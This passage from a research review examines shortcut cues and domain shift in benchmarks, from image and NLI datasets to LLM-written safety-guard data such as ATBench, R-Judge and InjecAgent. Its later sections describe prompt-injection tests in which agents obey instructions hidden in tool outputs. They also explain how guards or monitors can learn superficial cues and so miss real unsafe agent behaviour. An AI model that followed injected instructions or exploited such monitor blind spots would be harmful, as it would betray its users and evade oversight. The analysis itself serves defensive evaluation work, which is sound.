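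Their remedy is to minimize the penalty only among models that already fit the training domains as well as ERM does. They applied it to CORAL and two other methods and report significant improvements. They say it cannot work when the training domains share a strong misleading cue, because a model that ignores the cue must fit the training data less well and is therefore excluded by the constraint. A guard trained on data from several scenario generators would have this problem if all of them used "urgent" mostly in harmful requests.

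### Methods that do beat ordinary training

On some benchmarks, newer methods clearly outperform ERM. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) compared a dozen methods on DomainBed's five datasets of natural images and drawings. All the methods started from a version of CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million web images with their captions. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by choosing the label whose text best fits the picture.

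Teterwak and colleagues also split the test pictures by how well CLIP matched each one to its correct label before any training on the benchmark. They first dropped the worst matches, many of which were mislabeled, and the very best, which often had the correct label written in the picture.

| Method | All pictures | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
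| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| SWAD | 72.2% | 78.6% | 51.1% |
| MIRO | 75.0% | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Trained on the test domain as well | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Ordinary training (ERM) made CLIP worse on new domains, apparently because the network lost useful things it had learned from the web. MIRO and CLIPood limit that loss by keeping the model close to the original CLIP, and SWAD averages the model's weights over a stretch of training. CORAL, which is designed to make the domains look alike, did no better than ERM.

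Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretraining and learn little new from the training domains. The last two rows of the table support this. CLIPood scored 6.3 points below the model trained on the test domain on well-matched pictures and 18.7 points below it on poorly matched ones. Still, CLIPood beat ERM by 10.1 points on the poorly matched pictures, so its lead does not come only from pictures that CLIP already handled well.

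This comparison was less equal than DomainBed's because each method ran with the hyperparameters its inventors recommended, without a common search. On Terra Incognita, ERM scored 39.0% with CLIP, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached 47.2% with an older network trained on far fewer images. So part of the new methods' lead may come from a poorly tuned baseline, as in the papers DomainBed corrected.

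Equal testing in a different field gave a less negative result. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks that combine inputs such as video and sound. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods and chose models by training-domain validation. In their summary they call the gains over ERM marginal, which is fair for sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6%, ERM scored 65.6% and half of the methods did worse than ERM. But the gain was not marginal in motor fault detection, where the best method, MOOSA, scored 78.2% and ERM scored 69.9%.

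Their tables also show that three of the eight methods had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of dataset and inputs on which they trained with several source domains. The size of the lead and the ranking of the methods varied a lot. For example, one of the best methods for recognising actions in kitchens came last on motor faults. A developer could reasonably try MOOSA, but could not count on a gain of eight points. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) also stresses that the measured benefit of such methods depends heavily on the testing procedure.

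### Had the models already seen the "unseen" domains?

CLIP was trained on pictures from all over the web, which probably included drawings, so drawings may not have been a new domain for it. Its high scores on drawings and other unusual pictures nevertheless led many researchers to believe that very large training sets produce models that generalize to new domains.

The problem already affected DomainBed on a smaller scale. For all but the MNIST datasets, its networks were first trained to classify ImageNet, which is mostly photographs. When photographs were the held-out domain, the networks had therefore already been trained on similar images. Yu and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing networks in which only the last layer was trained, which leaves the ImageNet features unchanged, with networks trained in full, which can learn more from the benchmark's own domains.

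Yu and colleagues found that on Office-Home, training only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet gave higher accuracy on new domains (67.9%) than training the whole network (65.5%). On PACS sketches, which look nothing like ImageNet, training only the last layer gave 45.9% and training the whole network gave 77.1%. The advantage on Office-Home also disappeared when they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet images without labels. They conclude that some of the accuracy on supposedly new domains comes from ImageNet, and recommend starting from networks pretrained without labels. Relying on pretraining is sensible, but the results mislead when a benchmark credits them to the method, or when someone expects the same accuracy in a domain that the pretraining data lacked.

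*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim about web-scale training directly. An earlier study had removed close copies of the test pictures from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still generalized well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed that at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures, about 11 million, were still drawings, paintings and other "renditions". The training data therefore included many pictures in the same style as the test pictures, though none of the test pictures themselves. They call this domain contamination, to distinguish it from sample contamination, in which the test items appear in training.

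To remove it, they labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained a classifier to separate natural photographs from renditions, and used it to collect 57 million photographs. They then trained CLIP from scratch on these and on other sets of the same size. The table gives average accuracies on test sets from which they had also removed pictures from the wrong domain.

| 57 million training images | Natural photographs | Renditions |
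|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs stayed about the same. The ratio between the first and last rows hardly changed when the researchers repeated the experiment with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. They expect the ratio to hold for larger sets too, though commercial models have trained on many more than 57 million images.

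The model trained only on photographs did generalize to some extent, since 17.8% is far above chance when there are hundreds of possible labels. Some of that accuracy could come from renditions left in the training data by mistake, because the researchers set the classifier to be correct for about 98% of the pictures it called natural, and the remaining 2% could include around a million errors. But models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so they had learned something from the photographs that helped them recognize renditions.

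## Did cleaning the data or changing the training remove the shortcuts?

Comparing training domains cannot expose a misleading cue that they all share. Researchers therefore also tried to weaken the cues by changing the data or by training models in ways that made the cues less useful. Most of these repairs weakened the cues they targeted, but their effect on results from other datasets was mixed, and some introduced new cues.

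### Deleting or reweighting the easy examples

The simplest fix is to delete the training examples that contain shortcuts. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched the hypotheses in SNLI for short word patterns that tended to occur with one label. For example, 85.2% of the hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions. They removed every training example with a pattern that predicted a label more often than a chosen threshold, then retrained three models. Because a smaller training set lowers accuracy by itself, they also trained each model on random samples of the same size for comparison.

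The table gives the results for ESIM. In the "easy" test examples, all the patterns point to the correct label, and in the "hard" ones they all point to a wrong label.

| Training data | Share of SNLI kept | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 87.6% | 97.6% | 68.2% |
| Without patterns above 80% | 67% | 86.2% | 92.1% | 70.9% |
| Random sample | 67% | 86.9% | 97.3% | 67.9% |
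| Without patterns above 50% | 4% | 65.3% | 62.5% | 53.8% |
| Random sample | 4% | 76.8% | 94.6% | 48.9% |

With the 80% threshold, ESIM scored 2.7 points higher on the hard examples than it did with the full training set, but 1.4 points lower overall. The 50% threshold left too little data to train a good model. On MultiNLI, even the best threshold raised ESIM's score on the hard examples by less than a point. The same list of patterns was used to choose both the deletions and the hard examples, so the gain shows that ESIM relied less on those patterns, but not that it would do better on another dataset.

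Gururangan and colleagues had warned that deleting examples can create new artifacts. Suppose "no" appears in 900 contradictions and 100 other examples. If someone deletes the 900 contradictions because a hypothesis-only model gets them right, "no" becomes a perfect sign that the label is *not* contradiction. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by mostly targeting longer patterns, such as "There are no".

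Reweighting keeps all the examples but makes some count more than others. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, gave an example with hypothesis $h$ and label $y$ the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{P(y \mid h)}$$

Suppose 100 examples share a hypothesis, and 90 of them are contradictions, 5 are neutral and 5 are entailments. Each contradiction gets a weight of 1.11, and each of the other examples gets a weight of 20. Each label then has a total weight of 100, so the hypothesis no longer predicts the label. In practice, a model has to estimate the probability of each label given the hypothesis, and a small error in a low probability changes the weight a lot. Zhang and colleagues therefore limited the largest weights, which leaves some of the bias in place.

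They trained DIIN, one of the strong models of 2018, with and without the weights. These are its accuracies with one of the milder settings:

| Test set | Trained on SNLI: ordinary | Reweighted | Trained on MultiNLI: ordinary | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.0% | 83.6% | 68.5% | 64.2% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 62.0% | 57.8% | 76.2% | 71.5% |
| SICK | 52.1% | 53.5% | 56.7% | 58.4% |
| JOCI | 45.6% | 47.8% | 41.2% | 48.8% |

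Reweighting lowered accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI, even when DIIN had trained on one and was tested on the other. The two datasets share many cues, so ignoring them lowers accuracy on both. Reweighting raised accuracy on SICK and JOCI, whose makers did not ask workers to write a hypothesis for a given label. The largest gain was on JOCI, where Zhang and colleagues found that the cues from MultiNLI point to the wrong labels. The SICK scores are all still poor, since always guessing the dataset's most common label gives about 57% accuracy.

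### Machine-written wrong answers

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) tried to prevent artifacts while building the *SWAG* dataset. Each of its 113,000 questions gives a video caption and the start of the next one, and asks which of four endings is most likely. For example, after "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", the right answer is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys".

The right endings mostly came from real captions, while a language model wrote the wrong ones. A model could therefore find the answer by recognising who wrote it, much as the pneumonia detector could use the hospital. Adversarial filtering was supposed to hide the difference:

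1. The language model writes 1,023 different endings for each caption, and nine of them become the provisional wrong answers.
2. The researchers split the questions at random and train a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the other 20%, they replace up to two wrong answers that the classifier detects easily with endings that fool it better.
4. They repeat this with new random splits until the classifier stops getting worse.
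5. Workers compare the real ending with five of the remaining machine-written ones, and the researchers drop endings that are gibberish or too good.

The classifier combined four simple models that looked at style, such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Cleaning the data lowered its accuracy from about 60% to near chance. The cleaning seemed to have worked, because fastText scored only 29% on SWAG, compared with 25% for guessing. The best model Zellers and colleagues tested scored 59.2%, while people scored 88%. They warned that subtler artifacts probably remained.

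BERT soon scored 86.7%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained and tested it on incomplete versions of the questions to find out how.

| What BERT received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Caption and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with the words of each in random order | 60.4% |
| Guessing | 25% |

With only scrambled endings, BERT did slightly better than the best earlier model had done with the complete questions.

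A better filter alone would not have fixed this. When Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% on endings from SWAG's language model, but it fell below 30% on endings from OpenAI's first GPT model. A filter can only choose among the endings it is given, and those written by SWAG's language model evidently all had a style that BERT could recognise.

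The new dataset, HellaSwag, used GPT to write the endings and BERT to filter them. It also added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. Longer endings gave GPT more chances to write something that people would find absurd, but also made its writing easier for BERT to detect. As a compromise, HellaSwag uses two-sentence endings for the WikiHow passages. On the finished dataset, people scored 95.6% and BERT scored 47.3%.

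BERT did worse on each dataset when it was trained on the other. After training on SWAG, it scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, about 12 points less than after training on HellaSwag itself, and 28% on HellaSwag's WikiHow questions, which have no counterpart in SWAG. HellaSwag's wrong answers had been chosen to fool BERT, which probably lowered these scores, but BERT also lost about 15 points on SWAG when it was trained on HellaSwag instead.

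### Why a harder test may not be a fairer one

Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and both get only 40 of the same questions wrong. Someone makes a harder test by keeping only the 200 questions the first model got wrong. The first model scores 0% on this test and the second scores 80%, although they scored the same on the original questions.

Real filtering has a milder version of this problem. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four existing test sets with each of 18 models. It used AFLite, which deletes whole questions instead of replacing wrong answers. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal features, deletes the questions that most of them get right, and repeats.

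Most of the 18 models scored 80–90% on MultiNLI before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The ranking of the models also changed depending on which one was used for filtering. When the filter used the same pretrained model as the one being tested, the tested model never rose in the ranking. Nearly all dropped several places, except the weakest, which were already near the bottom.

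Human annotators also agreed least on the examples that remained after filtering. Some of these examples may be hard, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled, and a model can lose points on those for giving a reasonable answer.

A model can still rank first on a dataset it was used to filter, despite the penalty from filtering. Zellers and colleagues used BERT to filter HellaSwag, and BERT still beat the other models they tested on it. Phang and colleagues recommend testing many models and not judging a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model used to filter it.

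### People writing to fool a model

*Adversarial NLI* (ANLI; Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) asked workers to write examples that would fool a model. Each worker saw a passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit. If the model predicted the right label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Other workers checked the labels of the examples that had fooled the model. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the new data and started another round. The test sets from the three rounds contain only examples that fooled a model.

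The workers still knew the label before they wrote, so they could leave cues. Nie and colleagues looked for such cues with hypothesis-only versions of RoBERTa.

| RoBERTa version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences, trained on all the NLI data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| Hypothesis only, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | 33.1% | 29.4% | 32.2% |
| Hypothesis only, trained on ANLI | 51.0% | 42.6% | 41.5% |
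| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The second row shows that the cues from SNLI and MultiNLI no longer helped. The third row shows that ANLI had its own cues, though they were weaker than SNLI's. In rounds 2 and 3, the full model did only slightly better than the hypothesis-only model. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the test's difficulty, which is plausible, but the small gap also means that a score of 45% in round 3 is little evidence of inference.

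ANLI was also harder for the models that the workers had tried to fool than for other models. When Phang and colleagues trained a range of models on SNLI and MultiNLI, most scored near chance on rounds 2 and 3. RoBERTa, the workers' target in those rounds, scored well below chance.

Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised accuracy on a test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but barely changed it on the hard subset of SNLI (84.5% to 84.7%) or on a test with distracting negations (61.9% to 62.2%). The gain in numerical reasoning probably reflects what the workers wrote about, since about a third of the examples that Nie and colleagues examined from the first two rounds involved numbers or quantities.

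These comparisons cannot show whether trying to fool a model makes the data better, because ANLI also uses different passages and writers from the older datasets. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this by randomly assigning workers to write ordinary questions, questions that would fool the model BERT, or questions that would fool the model ELECTRA. All three groups saw the same passages. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions.

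Training on the adversarial questions helped on test sets that other researchers had collected in the same way. On the hardest of these, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time after training on questions that had fooled BERT, and 12.8% after training on ordinary ones. But on 12 other question-answering datasets, models usually did worse after training on adversarial questions than on ordinary ones. BERT did significantly better with ordinary questions on nine of the 12, and by more than 10 points on six of those nine. On questions about biomedical research, for instance, it scored 35.1% with ordinary training questions and 23.5% with adversarial ones.

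One likely reason is that the workers avoided questions that BERT answered well. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the adversarial questions, which had fooled BERT. A model trained only on the adversarial questions therefore gets little practice with dates. Adding them to existing ordinary data made the comparison more even on several datasets. Mixing the two kinds of data may also explain why ANLI did no harm, since Nie and colleagues added it to almost a million ordinary examples.

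### Small edits that change the answer

A contrast set pairs a test example with a copy edited as little as possible to change the correct label. Srikanth and Rudinger's test does this by rewriting the premise. A hypothesis-only model can get one example in each pair right but never both, because its input is the same for both.

Counterfactual edits weaken shortcuts in training data by changing an example so that its label flips. Suppose a harmful request says "Urgent: send the customer list to this stranger", and an editor makes it harmless by changing "this stranger" to "our sales manager". "Urgent" now appears once with each label, so it no longer predicts harm in the pair. This works for any cue the editor leaves in place, even one nobody has noticed, whereas deletion and reweighting work only on cues that some model has found.

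Kaushik and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, models trained on edited text generalized better to new datasets. They also suggest giving workers an existing question to edit when asking them to fool a model, which might prevent the shift away from dates.

The main weakness is that editors have habits too. If an editor usually makes a true sentence false by inserting "not", then "not" becomes a strong cue for contradiction. An editor may also change two things that always go together, such as the recipient's name and the tone of the message, and a model could learn either one. A hypothesis-only baseline on the edited data would detect the first problem but not necessarily the second.

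### Training alongside a biased model

The last repair leaves the data alone. A developer first trains a deliberately biased model, such as one that reads only the hypothesis, and then combines its predictions with those of the main model during training:

$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{main}}(y \mid \text{premise}, \text{hypothesis}) \times p_{\text{biased}}(y \mid \text{hypothesis})$$

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer proposed an ensemble method for known biases in 2019. Suppose the biased model gives contradiction a probability of 90% and the other two labels 5% each, while the untrained main model gives each label a third. The combined prediction is 90% for contradiction. If the correct label is contradiction, the combined error is small and the main model changes little. If the correct label is entailment, which the combined prediction gave only 5%, the correction to the main model's score for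 that label is nearly ten times as large. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the biased model gets wrong. The developer removes the biased model before using the main one.

Liu and colleagues tested a related method on InferSent, a model that turns the premise and the hypothesis into separate lists of numbers before comparing them. They attached a second, biased classifier, trained to predict the label from the hypothesis's numbers alone, and trained InferSent to produce numbers that would make that classifier fail.

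| Training method | All of SNLI | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| Against a hypothesis-only classifier | 81.6% | 92.5% | 59.9% |
| The same, with weights based on the known patterns | 80.9% | 78.2% | 67.3% |

The basic method lowered the overall score by almost three points and raised the score on the hard examples by only one point. The big improvement came from also using the list of patterns to weight each example. As with deletion, the same list defined the hard examples.

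The choice of biased model limits what this kind of training can fix. In the code-word dataset that Feng and colleagues built, a hypothesis-only model gives each label a probability of one third. Multiplying the main model's probabilities by this constant doesn't change its training, so it can still memorise the nine combinations of code words. Reweighting also fails because every example gets the same weight of 3. To address the word-overlap rules that McCoy and colleagues found, a developer would have to suspect those rules first and then use a different biased model.

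Training a model to ignore everything that can be predicted from the hypothesis alone can also go too far, removing sound general knowledge, such as that experts are sentient, along with the artifacts.

### What high scores on the repaired tests mean

HellaSwag outlasted SWAG, but current models have largely solved it too. In 2019, Zellers and colleagues estimated that matching human performance on it would take a billion hours of computing on a single graphics processor unless methods or hardware improved. Both have improved, and developers now report HellaSwag scores mainly as a routine check. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models and found that, on average, 68% of their answers stayed the same when the text that the endings are supposed to follow was removed.

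These are the results for the two largest models when they chose from a list of endings:

| Model | With the context | Without it | Right only with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 92% | 70% | 25% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 86% | 50% | 41% |

Both models scored far above the 25% expected from guessing, even without the context. Chizhov and colleagues used a language model to check the questions, and it found implausible wording in the wrong endings of 85.1% of them. One wrong ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. The model also found grammar mistakes or typos in 24.1% of the right endings, and in at least one wrong ending for 68.6% of the questions. Much of this gap could arise simply because each question has three wrong endings. If each wrong ending had mistakes as often as a right ending does, independently of the others, about 56% of questions would have at least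 one wrong ending with a mistake.

Some models may also have seen the questions in training, since HellaSwag is public. Chizhov and colleagues think this is not the main explanation, partly because models also gave many of the same wrong answers without the context. They cannot rule it out for models whose training data is secret.

Filtered datasets do not all have this weakness. In Winogrande, which was filtered with AFLite, a model picks which of two words fits a sentence. Gemma 3 12B, another open model, scored 58.9% with the sentence and 49.8% without it, which is no better than guessing. Chizhov and colleagues attribute the lower score to the one-word answers, which leave little room for differences in style, so the filter may not be the reason.

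A high score on HellaSwag shows that wrong endings chosen to be hard for BERT are no longer hard for a newer model. The newer model might be better at predicting everyday events or at detecting clumsy machine-written text. The last column of the table shows that Qwen and OLMo both use the context, since each needed it for at least a quarter of the questions. But Qwen's six-point lead is not evidence that it uses the context better than OLMo, because OLMo got many more of its correct answers only when given the context.

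## Does data written by language models carry the same kind of artifacts?

A model could answer many SWAG questions by recognising which endings a language model had written. A scenario generator usually avoids this problem because the same language model writes both the safe and the unsafe records. But as in SNLI, a writer who knows the label in advance may still write differently for each label. Experiments on natural language inference data show that language models do this too, and that they repeat themselves more than people do.

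### The SNLI instructions, given to language models

Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, producing about 134,000 sentence pairs per model. The researchers checked 300 pairs from each set and agreed with the intended label for 94% of GPT-4's pairs, 90% of Llama's and 84% of Mistral's, compared with 93% of SNLI's own. The new sentences shared few words with the human ones for the same premises, so the models were not just copying SNLI from memory.

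Proebsting and Poliak then trained two hypothesis-only classifiers, naive Bayes and BERT, on each set and tested them on new examples from the same source. Naive Bayes is a simple method that adds up the evidence from individual words. Guessing would give about 33% accuracy.

| Who wrote the hypotheses | Naive Bayes | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral | 80% | 86% |
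| Llama 2 | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% |

GPT-4's set had the most accurate labels and was the easiest to classify without the premise. Checking the labels would therefore not have revealed this problem.

The words that reveal the label are similar in model-written and crowd-written sentences. The models used general words such as "person" and "outdoors" for entailment, added feelings and purposes for neutral sentences, and described a conflicting activity for contradictions. But they drew on fewer ideas and repeated them far more often. "Swimming" occurs 16,281 times in GPT-4's training set, 92% of them in contradictions, while SNLI's "sleeping" occurs 1,747 times in a set of the same size. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. A classifier needs only a handful of words to reach high accuracy on the generated sets,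 whereas on SNLI it has to combine many weak cues.

Some of the words came from the instructions, which gave "The pets are sitting on a couch" as their example of a contradiction. In Mistral's data, both "sitting" and "couch" are signs of contradiction.

Proebsting and Poliak also tested each classifier on the other sources. These are BERT's results:

| Trained on | SNLI | Llama 2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
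|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Every classifier trained on one model's data did better on the other models' data than on SNLI, although the one trained on GPT-4's data scored only three points higher on Mistral's data than on SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak suggest that the models may have similar biases.

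Part of the pattern arises simply because the generated sets are easier to classify than SNLI. BERT scores 86–96% when trained and tested on the same generated set, but only 72% when trained and tested on SNLI. To allow for this, we can compare each score with that of a classifier trained on the target set itself. For example, BERT trained on Llama's data scores 25 points above chance on SNLI, which is 64% of the 39 points above chance that it scores when trained on SNLI. For BERT, this share averages 70% when the target is another language model's data and 64% when it is SNLI, a small difference. For naive Bayes, the averages are 67% and 49%. The language models do seem to favour the same words, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the raw scores.

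Among classifiers trained on other data, the one trained on human sentences did best on GPT-4's data, where it scored 88%. GPT-4 and the crowd workers had followed the same instructions, and GPT-4 may also have seen SNLI during training. A team that trains a guard on one model's scenarios and tests it on another's may therefore be testing it on the same cues, especially if both models received the same prompt. A more independent test would also change the prompt, the list of risks and the people who wrote them.

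### Telling one generator from another

Language models also differ from one another in their writing habits. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, applied dataset classification to text. They gave the same prompts to 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, collected 11,000 replies from each, and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each reply. It was right for 97.1% of held-out replies, compared with 20% for random guessing.

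These fingerprints are hard to remove. A classifier telling apart four smaller open models was 96.3% accurate on ordinary replies, 93.0% when the prompt asked for one short paragraph and 91.4% when it banned formatting. Shuffling the words in each reply made little difference, and accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the replies. A classifier trained on one collection of prompts still scored 88–99% on replies to prompts from other collections. But when Sun and colleagues changed only the sampling settings of a single model, a classifier could barely tell the replies apart (at most 59.6%, where guessing gives 50%). Changing a generator's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, therefore does little to create a new domain.

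As with the X-rays, a recognisable source helps predict the label only if some sources supply a higher proportion of unsafe examples than others. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a guard for agents, used 74 open language models as generators. Each model wrote pairs of texts, one risky and one harmless, with similar surface features. Recognising the generator therefore gives no information about the label, as long as later filtering keeps both texts in each pair.

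A classifier that relies on patterns in one generator's text can fail on another's, as BERT did when it moved from SWAG to HellaSwag, although the filtering against BERT exaggerated that failure. Testing a guard on text from a new generator can reveal reliance on patterns peculiar to the old one, but not on cues that similar prompts produced in both generators' text. Similarly, testing on new MultiNLI writers could not reveal habits that all the writers shared.

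### Where cues could enter ATBench

Li and colleagues describe how they made ATBench in enough detail for a reader to identify, at each stage, features that could become correlated with the label. Most of these correlations are only possibilities, and confirming them would require searching the finished records.

The pipeline first draws one of 8 risk sources, one of 14 failure modes, one of 10 kinds of harm, and some candidate tools. A planner then writes a blueprint with the user's task, the steps, the place where the risk appears, and the intended outcome, safe or unsafe. The label therefore comes before the text, as it did in SNLI. If the planner more readily generates harmful scenarios for payments than for weather reports, payment tools could end up mostly in unsafe records.

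Next, the language model Qwen3-235B writes the user's request, the tool calls, the tool outputs and the agent's replies. *AgentDoG*, which uses a closely related pipeline, explains that the planned outcome shapes the replies. In a safe record, the simulated agent detects the threat and defends itself, and in an unsafe record it misses the threat and carries on. A guard trained on these records could learn to look for words of caution, but real agents may voice a concern and go ahead anyway, or avoid the harm without comment. Two of the safe records printed in the ATBench paper end with the agent explaining what it "can't" do, though another contains no refusal.

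Two printed records, one safe and one unsafe, also have a tool output with a field named `_injected_instruction`. A real attacker would not mark the attack, so this cue would be missing from real logs. The field appears in both safe and unsafe records, so its presence alone does not reveal whether a record is safe, but a guard could find it and then check whether the agent carried on as usual. The cue therefore depends on a combination of parts, like the code words in the artificial inference dataset. Two examples cannot show how common the field is in ATBench.

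The pipeline protects against cues mainly by pairing records. It writes an unsafe version of each scenario, in which the agent fails, and a safe version, in which the risk is absent or the agent resists or handles it. The task and topic appear once with each label, so neither predicts the label. Some of the longer records contain a risk that is set up early and exploited later. The two versions of these records are identical until the risky step. *StepGuard* applies a similar idea to individual steps, using trajectories that begin the same way.

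Pairing cannot balance the features it deliberately varies between the safe and unsafe versions. When the safe version leaves out the risk, any trace of an attack predicts "unsafe", so a guard may learn to flag attacks instead of agents that fall for them. When the safe version keeps the attack, the label depends on the agent's response, so the simulated agent's stock phrases can also predict the label. Mixing both kinds of safe record helps because neither shortcut then works every time. AuraGen, another generator of training data, seems to have less protection against such shortcuts. As Wang and colleagues describe it, AuraGen first writes harmless trajectories and then injects risks into them, so any awkward joins would appear only in the risky class.

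Filtering can also undo the balance. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe record, and half the pairs are about payments and half about web searches. If a filter rejects 20 of the safe payment records and 20 of the unsafe search records, 80 safe and 80 unsafe records remain. The totals are still balanced, but the rule "payments are unsafe and searches are safe" is now right for 100 of the 160 records, or 62.5%. ATBench's final count of 503 safe and 497 unsafe records therefore doesn't show that its pairs are still intact.

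One of ATBench's filters uses a language model to check whether a record's labels match the behaviour in it. This catches mistakes, but it also favours records whose labels are obvious to a language model. The pipeline in *AgentDoG* kept about 52% of its trajectories and required the unsafe ones to show clearly either the harm or the path to it. Adversarial filtering, by contrast, removes the examples that are easy for a model.

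Language models also helped label the first release of ATBench. Four models, including GPT-5.2, gave the same verdict on 273 of its 500 records, and people spot-checked only a fifth of these. GPT-5.2's score of 90.0% on that release therefore partly measures its agreement with labels it helped produce.

For the larger release, the team's reviewers read every record. They changed only five safe/unsafe verdicts but made 165 corrections to the more detailed labels in 129 unsafe records. In a separate study, three graduate students rated the realism of 50 records at 4.09 out of 5 on average, with users' requests scoring lowest. Li and colleagues think this is because generated users tend to put all the background and conditions into one message, while real users may give less detail or spread it over several messages. This habit probably affects safe and unsafe records alike, so it probably doesn't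 help predict the label, but it does make ATBench a different domain from real use.

### Training a small model on 2,000 new trajectories

To check for generation artifacts, Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,000 new trajectories. They tested it on R-Judge and on ATBench's detailed labels. The table also includes the scores of GPT-5.4, which was not trained on these trajectories, and the accuracy expected from picking a category at random.

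| Test | Small model before | After | GPT-5.4 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, safe or unsafe | 81.0% | 87.6% | not reported | 50% |
| ATBench, risk source | 6.6% | 32.2% | 33.6% | 12.5% |
| ATBench, failure mode | 3.0% | 12.3% | 13.5% | 7.1% |
| ATBench, kind of harm | 8.2% | 31.5% | 30.2% | 10% |

Whether the R-Judge result shows transfer to real agent records, as Li and colleagues conclude, depends on where R-Judge's records came from.

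*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) contains 569 records, all with safety labels assigned by people. Of these, 414 came from InjecAgent, a test of whether agents obey instructions hidden in tool outputs. Another 81 came from ToolEmu, in which GPT-4 imitates the tools, and 24 came from AgentMonitor, a project on supervising agents. Annotators made the remaining 50 or so, partly by replacing risky actions in ToolEmu records with safe ones and partly by inventing cases and polishing them with ChatGPT.

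*InjecAgent* is largely machine-written. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 17 user requests, each with a tool output that contained a blank, and 62 attacker instructions. They corrected these by hand and put every instruction into every blank, which made 1,054 test cases. Each case assumes that the agent has already made the right first tool call and tests what it does next.

Most R-Judge records therefore contain a decision that a language model actually made, but in an artificial situation with no real user or attacker. The experiment on Qwen3.5-4B shows transfer from scenarios written by Qwen to scenarios written mostly by GPT-4. The scenarios are also less varied than the number of records suggests. The 414 records from InjecAgent share at most 17 user requests, an average of at least 24 records per request. A gain of 6.6 points is about 37 records, so a few requests could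 account for much of the gain.

The result is still some evidence of real skill. R-Judge has a different main generator and human labels, so a model that had learned only Qwen's phrasing should not have improved much on it.

But the model may also have learned a labelling convention. Yuan and colleagues count a risky action as unsafe if the agent did not ask the user to confirm it, even when the user had requested it. ATBench also treats acting without enough confirmation as a failure. A model could improve on both benchmarks by learning this rule, without getting better at recognising danger. The rule may be a good one, but a company that lets its agents act on explicit instructions would get many false alarms from such a model.

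This explanation is even more plausible for the detailed labels. Before training, the small model did worse than random picking on all three sets of categories, so it was probably misinterpreting their names or the answer format. If so, some of the improvement came from learning how to use the labels. After training, the model did much better than random picking, so it learned more than the format, but matching GPT-5.4 on these labels doesn't mean it understands trajectories as well as GPT-5.4 does. Three human annotators chose the official risk source 84.7% of the time, far more often than either model.

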